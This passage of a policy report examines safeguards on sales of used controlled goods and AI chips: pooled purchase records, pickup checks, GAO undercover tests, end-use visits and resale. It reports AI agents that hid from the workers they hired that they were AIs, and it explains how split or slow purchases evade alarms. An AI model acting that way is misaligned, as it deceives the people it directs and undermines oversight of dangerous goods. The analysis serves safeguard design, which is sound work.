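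The privacy objection to naming buyers of controlled goods is stronger here, because the pooled records would also cover purchases of ordinary machines, and a government could misuse those records. Limiting reports to a few categories and deleting them after a set period would reduce the risk, though early deletion would also help a buyer who spreads harmful purchases over a long time avoid detection.

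### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a million people buy used equipment in a year, and ten of them are setting up secret bakeries. A bakery needs five kinds of machine, and each secret baker buys all five that year. The receiving body raises an alarm when its records link one person to at least three of these kinds within twelve months.

Honest buyers will sometimes set off the alarm by chance. If each has a 0.4% chance of buying any particular kind of machine in a given month, and the purchases are independent, about 964 of them will do so. If the body can link each of a secret baker's purchases to the right person 75% of the time, it will catch about nine of the ten. The share of alarms that are correct is then:

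correct alarms ÷ all alarms = 9 ÷ (9 + 964) = 0.9%

The rule wrongly flags fewer than one honest buyer in a thousand, but there are so many more honest buyers that over 99% of alarms are false. Catching the tenth baker would hardly change that percentage, but a stricter threshold would change it a great deal.

| Kinds of machine needed for an alarm | False alarms | Secret bakers caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are correct |
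|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,050 | 9.8 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 964 | 9.0 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 23 | 6.3 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 91% |

The table overstates the accuracy of the strict rules because it treats purchases as independent, which real purchases aren't. Someone opening a lawful bakery also buys all five kinds of goods. If 200 lawful bakeries open that year, they add 200 false alarms to every row, and the share of correct alarms at a threshold of four falls from 21% to about 3%. Checking a business register would quickly clear most of these false alarms.

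A low share of correct alarms is tolerable if each alarm takes little time to check. At four hours each, the 973 alarms at a threshold of three would take about 3,900 hours, or the work of two full-time employees. The 20,060 alarms at a threshold of two would need 40 employees. The larger burden may fall on honest buyers, so an alarm should lead to a question or a short delay, and to a refusal only after a person has reviewed the case.

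### Many agents and many months

If a principal buys through several agents with separate accounts, the body will link fewer of the purchases. With a threshold of three, the number of secret bakers caught falls quickly:

| Chance of linking each purchase | Secret bakers caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 75% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.1 |

The 964 false alarms stay the same in every row because honest buyers have no reason to use several accounts. When the chance of linking a purchase is 25%, only about one alarm in 965 is correct, so the system mostly inconveniences innocent people. Better linking therefore helps more than a better list of combinations, and it depends on tracing agents and accounts back to one principal.

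A twelve-month window also misses slow buyers, such as someone who buys one machine every nine months and so takes 18 months to reach three. The body can look further back, but that gives honest buyers more time to reach three too. A three-month window gives 17 false alarms, a twelve-month window 964 and a 24-month window about 6,700. The last increase is about sevenfold because doubling the window nearly doubles the chance of each of the three purchases that trigger a false alarm.

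Waiting also costs the buyer money, because the first machine sits unused until the last one arrives. In the workshop example, the site alone cost $24,000 a year. But waiting takes an agent no effort, and a principal who already has a building pays almost nothing extra.

### Licenses, single reports and pooled records

| Question | Licenses for restricted goods | Reports from single sellers | Records pooled across sellers |
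|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | Somewhat, since each applicant faces a background check | A little, since sellers must also report attempts | Yes, if the body can link the purchases |
| Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | Partly: authorities can check criminal records but not future use | Largely, unless the order itself looks odd | Less, though it needs a true identity |
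| Can one mistaken approval be reused? | Yes, while the license lasts | Yes, at the same seller | Less easily, because each purchase prompts a new look at the total |
| Can a mistaken sale be undone? | Only if someone recovers the goods | Only if someone recovers the goods | The last purchase can be stopped, but the earlier ones have gone |

Pooled records do best on the first three questions, but they can reveal a combination only after several purchases have gone through. Getting goods back is slow even when the owners cooperate. After GAO's 2003 report, the military urged state police agencies to return defective protective suits or use them only for training. By the end of October 2004, the agencies had sent back 71, according to GAO. The receiving body has a better chance of acting in time when the purchase is a heavy machine, because the seller can still have it for days or weeks after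 the winning bid, until the truck arrives.

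## Handing over the goods

The seller has those days because software can't collect a machine, so people have to load it onto a truck. Delivery therefore gives the seller a separate, final check before the goods leave. Warehouse staff can compare the order with the person who comes to collect it, which nobody could do during the online purchase, but they don't always do so. In 2006 and again in 2017, GAO's undercover investigators drove away from military warehouses with more than $1 million of goods.

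### Who may collect

Before a military unit can collect property in person, the disposal branch must have a letter from the unit on file, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Letter of Authorization*. The letter must be less than a year old and include the names, contact details and digital signatures of the officers who may sign for goods. The driver then shows valid identification and a release form signed by the supply officer or someone that officer has authorized. Federal agencies and donation customers, including police and fire departments, must also book an appointment (DLA's *Letters of Authorization*).

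Members of the public face simpler rules. Army MWR, the Army's recreation service, sells used furniture and fitness and lawn equipment online. Buyers collect the goods by appointment on weekdays and load them themselves. Anyone without a military ID card needs a pass to enter the base, so a collection leaves a record of who came.

Once payment has cleared, commercial auctioneers commonly release a machine to any driver with the right paperwork. This suits distant buyers, who would rather hire a trucking company than travel. It also suits AI agents, because they can book a truck online and the driver needs to know only the machine's weight and the pickup and delivery addresses. The trucking company's record of where it took the machine may still help an investigator. Small items sent by parcel don't involve a pickup, and the seller learns only a delivery address.

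### GAO's invented police agency

The Defense Logistics Agency gives excess military property to police forces through its Law Enforcement Support Office (LESO) program. Between 1991 and 2017, the program transferred property that originally cost more than $6 billion to over 8,600 agencies. About 4% to 7% of the items were controlled, so they could not go to the general public.

In late 2016, GAO's investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, built it a website and emailed an application to the program office. Staff said they would approve the application once it was corrected, and they did so in early 2017. When they also asked which law authorized the agency's work, the investigators sent back an invented provision of the U.S. Code. GAO found that staff never phoned anyone at the agency or visited its address. The program did not require a supervisor to approve every federal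 application.

A heavy workload doesn't seem to explain this. Only 25 federal agencies were taking part in April 2017, so staff could have phoned every agency's headquarters in a day or two.

Once admitted, the investigators could view the stock and request items online. They requested goods at four sites, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers*. In less than a week, the program approved over 100 controlled items worth an estimated $1.2 million. The items included night-vision goggles, infrared illuminators, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs, some of which could become lethal with parts that anyone can buy. One item accounted for more than $600,000 of the total.

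An investigator then collected the goods from three sites, using false identification to get past security. At two of them, the staff who handed over the goods did not ask for identification, although the agency's guidance required it. One site also gave the investigator 51 illuminators when the paperwork said 48. That site had no checklist for recording the quantity, the date and who had filled the order, although another site's paperwork included one.

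Asking for identification at every site would probably not have stopped the investigator, who also got the goods at the third site, which did ask. An identity check at pickup confirms that the collector is the person named on the order, but not that the organization behind the order exists. The program office had already mistakenly accepted that it did.

GAO made four recommendations. The agency agreed to all of them, and GAO has since closed them as implemented.

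| What GAO recommended | What the Defense Logistics Agency did |
|---|---|
| Verify federal applicants, for example through a supervisor's approval, a call to headquarters or a visit | From November 2017, required each federal agency to appoint a coordinator in writing and sign an agreement, and introduced a fuller application form and stricter vetting |
| Make sure that site staff check the collector's identification | Trained staff in August 2017 |
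| Make sure that site staff check the type and quantity of goods before they leave | Said that it already had such a policy, and trained staff in August 2017 |
| Assess the risk of fraud at every stage of the program | Had its inspector general assess the risks and test the fixes |

The agency made some changes before GAO published its report. In April 2017, the agency's officials visited 13 of the federal agencies in the program. It also began requiring applicants to sign a statement that their agency was legitimate. The visits were the better safeguard, because anyone willing to invent an agency would also be willing to sign a false statement.

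Between December 2017 and March 2018, the inspector general's investigators ran seven probes of the new controls and concluded that the fixes were effective and the program needed no further action. This is better evidence than a revised manual because the investigators tested the controls in practice. But GAO's summary doesn't describe the probes or give the number that staff stopped. With only seven probes, checks that still let through one false collector in five would have a 21% chance of stopping all of them. Several of the fixes also relied on training, which is lost as staff leave.

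The program office handled the whole application by email. An AI agent could now manage that kind of correspondence, but it could not have driven to three warehouses.

### Two warehouses in 2006

In June 2006, a few months after making online purchases under a false name, GAO's investigators posed as employees of a real military contractor and visited two warehouses in different East Coast states, a day apart. They left with about $1.1 million of goods and paid nothing. A signal converter used on a naval surveillance aircraft accounted for $882,586 of that. The rest included two missile launcher mounts, 16 body armor vests and a new antenna that had cost $120,000.

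According to GAO, warehouse staff let the investigators search for items unsupervised, helped them find others and then helped load the van. Nobody asked the contractor whether the investigators worked there. Staff at the second warehouse seemed unaware of what had happened at the first.

The contractor found out because an official monitoring its requisitions noticed some that didn't look like the company's own. He contacted the first warehouse, got a phone number from the visitors' paperwork and called it. The investigators, who had just left the second warehouse, told him it was a government test.

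One person reading a list noticed what two warehouses had missed, but only after the goods were gone. If the first warehouse had contacted the company and waited for an answer, the official could have stopped the collection. Even a message sent after the first visit might have prevented the second.

Notifying the party named on an order works only if that party is real and pays attention. The agency GAO invented would have confirmed its own order in 2017. A real agency may not notice a false order. In a survey for the 2017 report, 5 of 13 federal agencies said they did not track the controlled property their field offices got through the program, or did not know whether they did. A seller therefore needs to check that each new customer exists and notify existing customers of each order.

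For an automated purchase, the seller should notify the principal. Someone whose agent misjudged their needs and bought a ten-ton press would then find out before it left the seller's yard. However, many agents can read and answer their users' email, so an emailed notice might never reach a person. For controlled goods, the seller should contact the person named as liable, using contact details it has verified independently.

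### Agents that hire people

An agent with no staff could try to hire someone to collect the goods. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that hiring a person gives an agent that person's physical abilities, including driving and moving objects. The argument is sound, but agents don't yet seem to hire many people.

The best-known service is RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 to let agents hire people. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles and gives collecting a package as an example job. A customer sets the task and the proof required, and either the customer or an agent picks the worker. The site holds the payment in escrow until the customer approves the proof.

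The number of profiles says little about how much work there is. Two studies have counted the listings:

- Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings in February. Software connections, as opposed to the ordinary website, accounted for 99 of them, though a person may have been behind some of these. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 14 listings required someone to be at a particular place.
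- YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman, at the end of May. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the customer, and these came from just 20 customer names. Nobody had verified the labels. Of the 72, 54 asked for some physical action, compared with 45% of the tasks with a human label.

The number of listings doesn't show how many jobs were completed. Customers had already canceled 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures for filled places contradict one another, so we can't tell from them how many people got work. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

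Reports of individual jobs are not encouraging either. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 package pickup that attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. A WIRED reporter offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, along with marketing material for a startup. Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that the typical job was holding a sign in public. RentAHuman's founder says on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, that within two weeks the company reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue, or 4 cents per user per month.

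Larger companies also see little of this demand. Agents ordered about 500 of the 320 million trips that Uber's drivers and couriers made in the week of Halloween 2026, or one in 640,000 (Dellinger, 2026, *The AI Agents Can't Find Anyone to Help Yet*). The count may leave out agents that Uber didn't recognize. The head of the freelance site Upwork told an interviewer that a small number of agents tried to hire people there, mostly without success, CDO Magazine reports.

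Andon Labs, the company that helped run Anthropic's office shop, has had more success. Its agent Bengt hired a man to assemble a gym, phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. These hires are good evidence that an agent can recruit and direct people. But a company with money, premises and staff backed both agents, so the hires are weak evidence that an agent could do so alone.

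### Do workers know who is directing them?

AI agents often don't tell the people they hire that they are AIs. RentAHuman's customer-type field was set to "human" on 300 of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings, including all 99 that arrived through software. Luna did not initially tell the people it hired that it was an AI, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Bengt did not tell the gym worker either, or mention the camera. The worker guessed anyway, because the caller "sounded like a bot", and he had no complaints when Andon Labs phoned him afterwards (*Towards a happy future with AI employers*).

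A worker who knew that the boss was software would still not know who was responsible for the job. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the other party to the contract could be the agent's developer, the account holder or the website. Andon Labs avoided this problem by employing Luna's workers itself, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026). A courier with a question about a strange order would need a similar arrangement, with a named person to call.

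### A check, or just a pair of hands?

People who work with an agent every day can help catch its mistakes. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the staff put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The staff knew what the café needed and could say so without losing the day's pay, but they caught some of these mistakes after the goods had arrived.

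A courier on a one-off job has neither advantage. The listing describes the task but not its purpose, and the courier gets paid for finishing it. A crate containing a controlled component looks much like any other crate. An agent can also be persistent. When the WIRED reporter hesitated over the flowers, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

One worker's refusal may not matter much, because the agent can ask someone else. Suppose a pickup looks suspicious enough for 90% of couriers to turn it down, and they decide independently. If 30 couriers apply, as they did for the $40 package, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

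As the warehouse staff of 2006 showed, people whose job includes checking goods may only move them. Staff are an effective check when someone has told them what to look for and will support them if they refuse to hand the goods over.

Sellers could ask more of the people who collect the goods. Dellinger reports that in November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from making bookings, partly because an agent can't vouch that a traveler's bags contain nothing prohibited. For a similar reason, an auctioneer of controlled goods could require the person collecting them to state in person who they are collecting for and where the goods are going. Some would lie or repeat what the agent had told them, but a courier who has to sign such a statement has a reason to ask questions before accepting the job.

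Hiring websites could also screen their listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of their 303 listings as likely abuse, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labeling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Most such rules would not flag an order to collect a crate, because it would look harmless.

### Delivery and the scaling test

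| Question | Identity check at pickup | Notice to the party on the order | Hired worker's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | Yes, in trips and appointments, though one trip can cover many items | Not in money, but each order is another chance for someone to notice | Slightly, since asking another worker is cheap |
| Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | Partly, because documents can be false | No, if the seller finds the contact details itself | Almost entirely |
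| Can one mistaken approval be reused? | Yes, if staff trust the order behind it | No, if every order needs a new reply | Yes, the worker may take the next job too |
| Can a mistaken sale be undone? | Yes, until the goods leave | Yes, if the reply comes before the goods leave | Yes, if the worker refuses or brings the goods back |

Notifying the named party achieves the most for the effort involved, but the seller must be willing to wait. Some sellers aren't. The Defense Logistics Agency tells its customers that its disposal sites can't hold property for them. For a heavy machine such as a lathe, though, waiting two working days would rarely delay the truck.

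## Checks after the sale

Once the buyer has the goods, the seller can't stop the sale, but officials can still find out where the goods went. The US government sends people to visit some foreign buyers of controlled goods and tries to recover surplus it sold by mistake. Either method can expose a false statement that every earlier check missed.

The US has three end-use check programs, all for goods that go abroad. None of them covers a lathe that a workshop in Ohio buys at auction and keeps there.

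### How an end-use check runs

GAO's *Export Controls*, a 2025 report on firearms exports, describes how the State and Commerce Departments run their checks:

1. Analysts pick a case. They look for parties on a watch list, unfamiliar foreign companies and unusual shipping routes.
2. They choose the timing and the party. A pre-license check comes before the government approves the export, and a post-shipment check comes after the goods have left. The party can be the final user, the purchaser or a company that handles the goods on the way.
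3. An official visits. State relies mainly on embassy staff, and Commerce on its export control officers, who are law enforcement staff posted abroad.
4. The official compares what is there with the license. Does the company exist? Did it order and receive the goods, and does it store and use them as agreed?
5. The agency records the result as favorable, unfavorable or, if the official can't confirm that the party is genuine, unverified.

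After an unfavorable result, the agency can deny or revoke licenses, add the party to its watch list or refer the case to investigators. A favorable result may cover less than it seems to. For example, a visit to a freight company can confirm that it is shipping an item properly without showing where the item ended up.

Export control officers carried out about 55% of Commerce's firearms checks from fiscal 2021 to 2023. Agents on two-week trips from the United States did 38%, and diplomats did the other 7%, in effect as a favor, because Commerce had no written agreement with their agencies. At least twice, local embassy employees did a check alone without Commerce's knowledge, although its policy forbids this except in extraordinary circumstances. No export control officer was responsible for 26 of the 36 countries that the government considers high-risk for firearms.

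The State Department has similar problems. Its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), observed a check that did not follow the guidance, partly because the department had no standard training for the officers who make the visits.

### Three programs and their numbers

The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers commercial exports of military goods. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers equipment that the US government provides to foreign governments. The Commerce Department's checks cover many firearms and dual-use goods, including AI chips.

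| | Blue Lantern (State) | Golden Sentry (Defense) | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Over 390 started in fiscal 2025 | At least four routine checks a year per embassy office, plus yearly inventories of sensitive items | 1,840 in fiscal 2025 |
| Bad results | 27% of over 350 closed cases | No comparable rate | 8% for firearms, fiscal 2021–2023 |
| Staff | Embassy staff with other duties | Military cooperation offices at embassies | 11 export control officer posts in October 2024 |
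| Volume | Roughly 20,000–25,000 license applications a year | $117.9 billion of transfers in fiscal 2024 | About 30,500 license applications in 2025 |
| Share checked | Roughly 1.6–2% | All sensitive items, under the rules | 6% |

The shares for State and Commerce are the number of checks divided by the number of license applications. They are approximate because one license can cover many shipments and some checks concern exports that didn't need a license.

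The State Department started a third more Blue Lantern checks in fiscal 2025 than the year before, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department's watch list had about 295,000 entries, and names on applications matched it 173,514 times, or about 440 times for every check. A match by itself therefore rarely leads to a visit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, reported 1,840 checks in its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 1,786 of them after shipment and 54 before approving a license, so a buyer usually has the goods before anyone visits. The bureau's officers abroad made about 88% of the checks. If there were still 11 of them, each made about 147 checks, or roughly three a week, on top of their other duties.

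The share of applications checked has risen, but partly because there were fewer applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a separate report on the bureau's workforce, gives 1,033 checks and 24,782 applications for 2013, or 4.2%. In 2023 there were 1,509 checks and 37,943 applications, or 4.0%. If there had been as many applications in 2025 as in 2023, the share checked in 2025 would have been 4.8%. The bureau's enforcement side had 247 positions in fiscal 2024, but these include investigators and analysts as well as the people who make visits.

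The figure is much lower for shipped goods than for applications. The Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that officers check less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the bureau doesn't have the money for enough checks, including in countries where companies are known to send chips on to Russia.

Under the Golden Sentry program, officials visit buyers and count equipment. Staff at each embassy's military cooperation office must make at least one routine check a quarter, usually during other official business. On one such visit, an official noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the foreign army had passed them to an unauthorized unit.

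Sensitive items get closer attention; National Law Review's examples are night-vision devices, drones and portable anti-aircraft missiles. Every year staff must inspect the storage site and check each item's serial number, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). One official told GAO he always looked at the seals on missile containers, and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

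The rule of checking everything is hard to follow in a war. The DoD OIG (2024) found that inventories were overdue in June 2023 for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of closely monitored equipment in Ukraine, or 59% by value. Compliance later improved markedly as the US added staff and expanded the monitoring, according to The Intercept (2025).

An inventory can account for every rifle in a store without showing what soldiers did with them the week before. In 2022, GAO found that Golden Sentry's monitoring was not designed to detect whether a government was using equipment for an unauthorized purpose.

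### When nobody acts on a bad result

Punishment can be severe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, and the bureau imposed $108 million in civil penalties. In one case, a court sentenced Stanislav Romanyuk to 33 months in prison over a machine tool meant for Russia. The tool was a jig grinder, which finishes holes in metal very precisely.

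Follow-up on government-to-government transfers is much weaker. By February 2025, the Defense Department had recorded 158 possible violations, most of them from 2019 onward. The State Department is responsible for investigating these, but the records gave no status or finding for 76 of them. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. The State Department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019.

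In 2020, State received a report that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization. When GAO asked about the case in 2025, the official responsible did not remember it. Another report said that an adversary had obtained an anti-tank missile. The record included the missile's serial number, but the official had not investigated. GAO also looked at 12 incidents involving 12 governments and found that the US had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those governments while the incidents were under investigation.

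State had no required steps or deadlines for these investigations, and officials said other duties came first. More visits would only have added to a backlog that nobody was working through.

### Why 27% is not the rate of misuse

Blue Lantern's 27% unfavorable rate describes cases that analysts picked because something looked wrong. Suppose that buyers misuse 1,000 of 100,000 exports, or 1%. If analysts who are good at spotting trouble choose 1,000 exports to check, they might find 270 misused and report an unfavorable rate of 27%. If they chose 1,000 at random from the same 100,000, they would expect to find ten, or 1%.

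An unfavorable result also doesn't prove misuse. In fiscal 2025, the most common reason for one was that the foreign party refused to cooperate, which happened in 55 of roughly 95 cases. A company might refuse because it has resold the goods or doesn't want American officials in its factory. Officials had negative information about the party or considered it unreliable in 29 cases, could not confirm that it had ordered or received the goods in 20, and could not confirm that it existed in nine. Some cases had more than one reason.

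Checks can also miss violations. A buyer who knows that a visit is coming can have the goods ready, then move them a week later.

The share of checks with favorable results depends on who does the checking and how they choose cases. The State Department reported favorable results for 73% of its firearms checks in fiscal 2017 to 2019. The Commerce Department took over most of these exports in 2020 and reported 92% for fiscal 2021 to 2023. Buyers may have become more honest, but the two agencies also chose cases differently and sent different people to check them, and the State Department's figures included fully automatic weapons.

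The same caution applies to trends. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that Blue Lantern's unfavorable rate was more than a third in fiscal 2024. The drop to 27% may be progress, or the extra checks may have reached less suspicious buyers. Regional rates are even less reliable. The rate for South and Central Asia tripled to 50%, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16.

A random sample would give a better estimate. If Commerce chose 200 of its 1,840 checks at random and 5% had bad results, the true rate of bad results would probably be within three percentage points of that. Random checks catch fewer offenders than targeted ones, but using about a tenth of the checks this way seems worthwhile because nobody can say whether misuse is rising or falling.

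### Resale after a lawful first sale

An end-use certificate binds the buyer who signs it, but that buyer can sell to someone who has signed nothing. *Internet Sales* (Kutz, 2008), testimony to Congress, describes GAO's investigation of this resale market between January 2007 and March 2008. Using false identities, investigators bought a dozen sensitive military items, mostly on eBay and Craigslist, and received them "no questions asked".

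Kutz describes ten of the purchases in detail. Their origins were very different:

| Origin of the item | Cases | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen, or apparently stolen | 5 | Body armor (three cases), a uniform, protective gear against chemical and biological weapons |
| Unknown | 2 | Antennas for the F-14 and for military helicopters |
| Distributors who could legally sell in the United States | 2 | Night-vision goggles, infrared identification tabs |
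| The military's surplus sales, according to the seller | 1 | A Kevlar helmet |

The helmet is the clearest case of resale after a lawful surplus sale. The seller, a civilian in Illinois, said he had bought helmets from the military's sales website and signed an end-use certificate, which barred him from exporting them without a license. His eBay listing said the helmet could not be exported, but bidders in Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Thailand won some of his helmet auctions. He told investigators he had canceled those sales and never shipped a helmet abroad. Over about six months, he completed helmet auctions worth $21,000.

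If he was telling the truth, the certificate worked only because he chose to keep his promise. Nobody in the military was watching the auctions. The military would now scrap such a helmet, but code Q goods marked 6 could follow the same route.

A retired Marine colonel obtained 28 pairs of the night-vision goggles from an authorized distributor and sold most of them to military units and public agencies. He sold the rest to ten people through his personal eBay account. He said he always asked buyers whether they were US citizens, but he did not ask GAO's investigator. The sale was legal, although it broke the manufacturer's distribution policy.

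Theft was the bigger problem in GAO's sample. One seller had completed auctions for more than 600 items related to body armor, worth about $60,000, and much of the armor appeared to be stolen. Checks on surplus buyers would not have stopped the sale of stolen armor. GAO chose which items to include and mostly relied on the sellers' accounts of where they came from, so the table can't show what share of the items on the market were stolen or came from surplus sales.

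Two store owners who bought gear from service members had kept the sellers' names in their shop records. GAO checked those names against a military database and found that several of the sellers were still on active duty. An agent that buys and resells goods could keep much fuller records than a shopkeeper, if its principal or the marketplace required it.

### A casino and seven naval vessels

Ships are a good test of checks after a sale because they are hard to hide. In both cases below, the ships were easy to find, but the seller couldn't control what happened to them.

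The Soviet Union launched the aircraft carrier *Varyag* in Ukraine in 1988, but work stopped a few years later with the ship about two-thirds complete. In 1998 Ukraine sold the hull for $20 million to Chong Lot, a Macau company that said it would turn the ship into a floating hotel and casino. There was good reason to doubt this, because Macau's harbor was too shallow for the ship and the company had no license to run a casino there.

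Turkey held up the tow through the Bosporus for more than a year on safety grounds, then let it pass in November 2001. The hull arrived in March 2002 in Dalian, a Chinese port with a large shipyard, instead of Macau. China commissioned it as the carrier *Liaoning* on September 25, 2012. Xu Zengping, the businessman behind the purchase, told the *South China Morning Post* in 2015 that he had been acting for the Chinese navy and that the casino was a cover story.

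Calling Macau's harbor authorities before the sale would have been more useful than ten years of inspections after it. An end-use check would have found the ship in Dalian on the first visit, but by then Ukraine had been paid and a foreign state held the hull and wanted to keep it.

The main issue in the Norwegian case was who the buyer was. In the early 2010s, Norway's armed forces sold a support ship and six fast attack craft, stripped of their weapons, to a British company, CAS Global. Officials did not establish who would end up using them. In 2014 the newspaper *Dagbladet* revealed that vessels from the sale were in Nigeria, with a security company linked to Government Ekpemupolo, a former militant leader known as Tompolo.

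A company from a friendly country had bought the vessels, so the sale looked safe on paper. The Norwegian parliament held a hearing on it in 2015. In 2017 a Norwegian district court sentenced a former defense official to prison for taking bribes in connection with the sales. The bribery suggests better paperwork might not have been enough, because a corrupt official can approve a certificate that an honest one would question. An independent check on the final user would have been harder to corrupt.

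Removing the weapons limited the damage from the Norwegian craft, which reached Nigeria without missiles or torpedoes but were still fast and sturdy. The *Varyag*, by contrast, kept its hull and flight deck, the parts China most needed.

### Getting goods back

When the US military's reviews of completed sales found that an item had been sold by mistake, the sales contractor contacted the customer and tried to get it back.

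The sale of roughly 1,400 F-14 parts in February 2007 tested this process. In July 2007, GAO reported that the recovery was still incomplete. Some customers denied receiving their parts, and the contractor could not find them. The contractor was reviewing the sales to determine whether its staff had handed the parts over.

When a customer denies receiving a part, the customer may be lying, or the warehouse may have lost the part or put it in someone else's lot. Without a reliable record of the handover, the seller can't prove that the customer has the part, an honest customer can't prove that they don't, and investigators don't know whether to search the customer's premises or the contractor's warehouse.

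A signed cover sheet for a batch lot proves only that the customer took a pallet. For controlled goods, the receipt should list each stock number, quantity and serial number, and both the warehouse employee and the collector should sign it. A photograph of the open crate would help with small parts.

Legal ownership is less of an obstacle. Congress passed section 2790 of title 10 of the US Code after the F-14 sales. Under that section, someone who holds military property that left the government in breach of the disposal rules generally has no right to it, and the government can seize it. This can apply to a later buyer too, but investigators need to know who has the item.

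Every resale makes an item harder to trace. If each owner has an 80% chance of keeping a record of the next one, investigators can follow an item through three resales only 51% of the time. A person might take months to resell a surplus part three times. Software that buys and lists goods automatically could do it in days, before the military had noticed its mistake. Barring resale for 30 days would leave time for the review, and an honest buyer would lose little. A full refund plus the cost of shipping would give that buyer a reason to answer the contractor's call.

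### Applying the scaling test

| Question | End-use visits | Terms that bind the first buyer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | Yes, because each shipment can lead to a visit | No | Hardly, since a buyer who cooperates loses only the goods |
| Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | Less, because an official looks for the goods | Almost entirely | Yes, if the handover records are poor |
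| Can one mistaken approval be reused? | Yes, a favorable result makes the buyer look reliable next time | Yes, for later lots | Yes, until the seller notices the mistake |
| Can a mistaken sale be undone? | Not by the visit itself | Only if someone enforces the terms | Yes, if investigators can find the goods |

Unlike checks before the sale, visits favor the inspector when a buyer makes repeated purchases. If officials visited a random 6% of shipments, a buyer who split an order into 30 shipments would have an 84% chance of at least one visit. At 1%, the chance would be 26%. The repetition helps the inspector only if the agency links all 30 shipments to one principal, and even then some of the goods may be gone by the first visit.

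A visit is also difficult for software to fake. An agent can produce a convincing photograph of an oscilloscope, but a visiting officer can check whether the oscilloscope is actually there. The Defense Logistics Agency could visit a small random share of domestic buyers of code Q goods and ask to see the goods.

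## Used AI chips and servers

An official may be able to check an AI server's location remotely because the server connects to a network, whereas most used machines can be checked only by visiting them. An AI agent can also use a server remotely to run itself or another copy of itself, without needing a skilled operator as it would for a lathe.

AI models run mainly on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Most are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). The GPUs relevant here are, from oldest to newest, the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. The US has restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China since 2022, but companies can legally resell them within the US.

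### Who sells used accelerators

The largest cloud companies supply most of the used accelerators on the market as they replace old chips, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Bitcoin miners and companies that have given up on AI projects also sell them. A bankrupt AI company's servers can be sold under court supervision, just as a bankrupt factory's machinery can. Specialist resellers test the equipment, and smaller cloud companies buy much of it.

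Sales can be very large. In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions offered 9,600 A100s in 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, including shipping (Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*). SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July, had received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips.

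The size of the market is uncertain. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) values the chips that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but this is a vendor's estimate with no published method. Even if the figure is right, it is less than 2% of the $300 billion that Philpot says the largest cloud companies spend on GPUs each year.

On Stoa, a marketplace for AI hardware, part of the buying process is already automated. A buyer can describe an order in plain language, and an AI drafts the request for a quote (*The market behind AI hardware*). The buyer can change every field, and Stoa says it verifies both buyer and seller.

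### Used does not mean cheap

Stoa's prices for August 2026 are a rough guide, because Stoa calls some of its figures illustrative and doesn't separate new chips from used ones. The rents for the three newer chips come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the A100 range comes from Philpot's figures for early 2026.

| Chip | Price | Rent per hour | Months of constant rent that equal the price |
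|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | $9,490 | $1.29–$3.43 | 4–10 |
| H100 | $25,860 | $3.28 | 11 |
| H200 | $33,850 | $4.56 | 10 |
| B200 | $43,860 | $6.75 | 9 |

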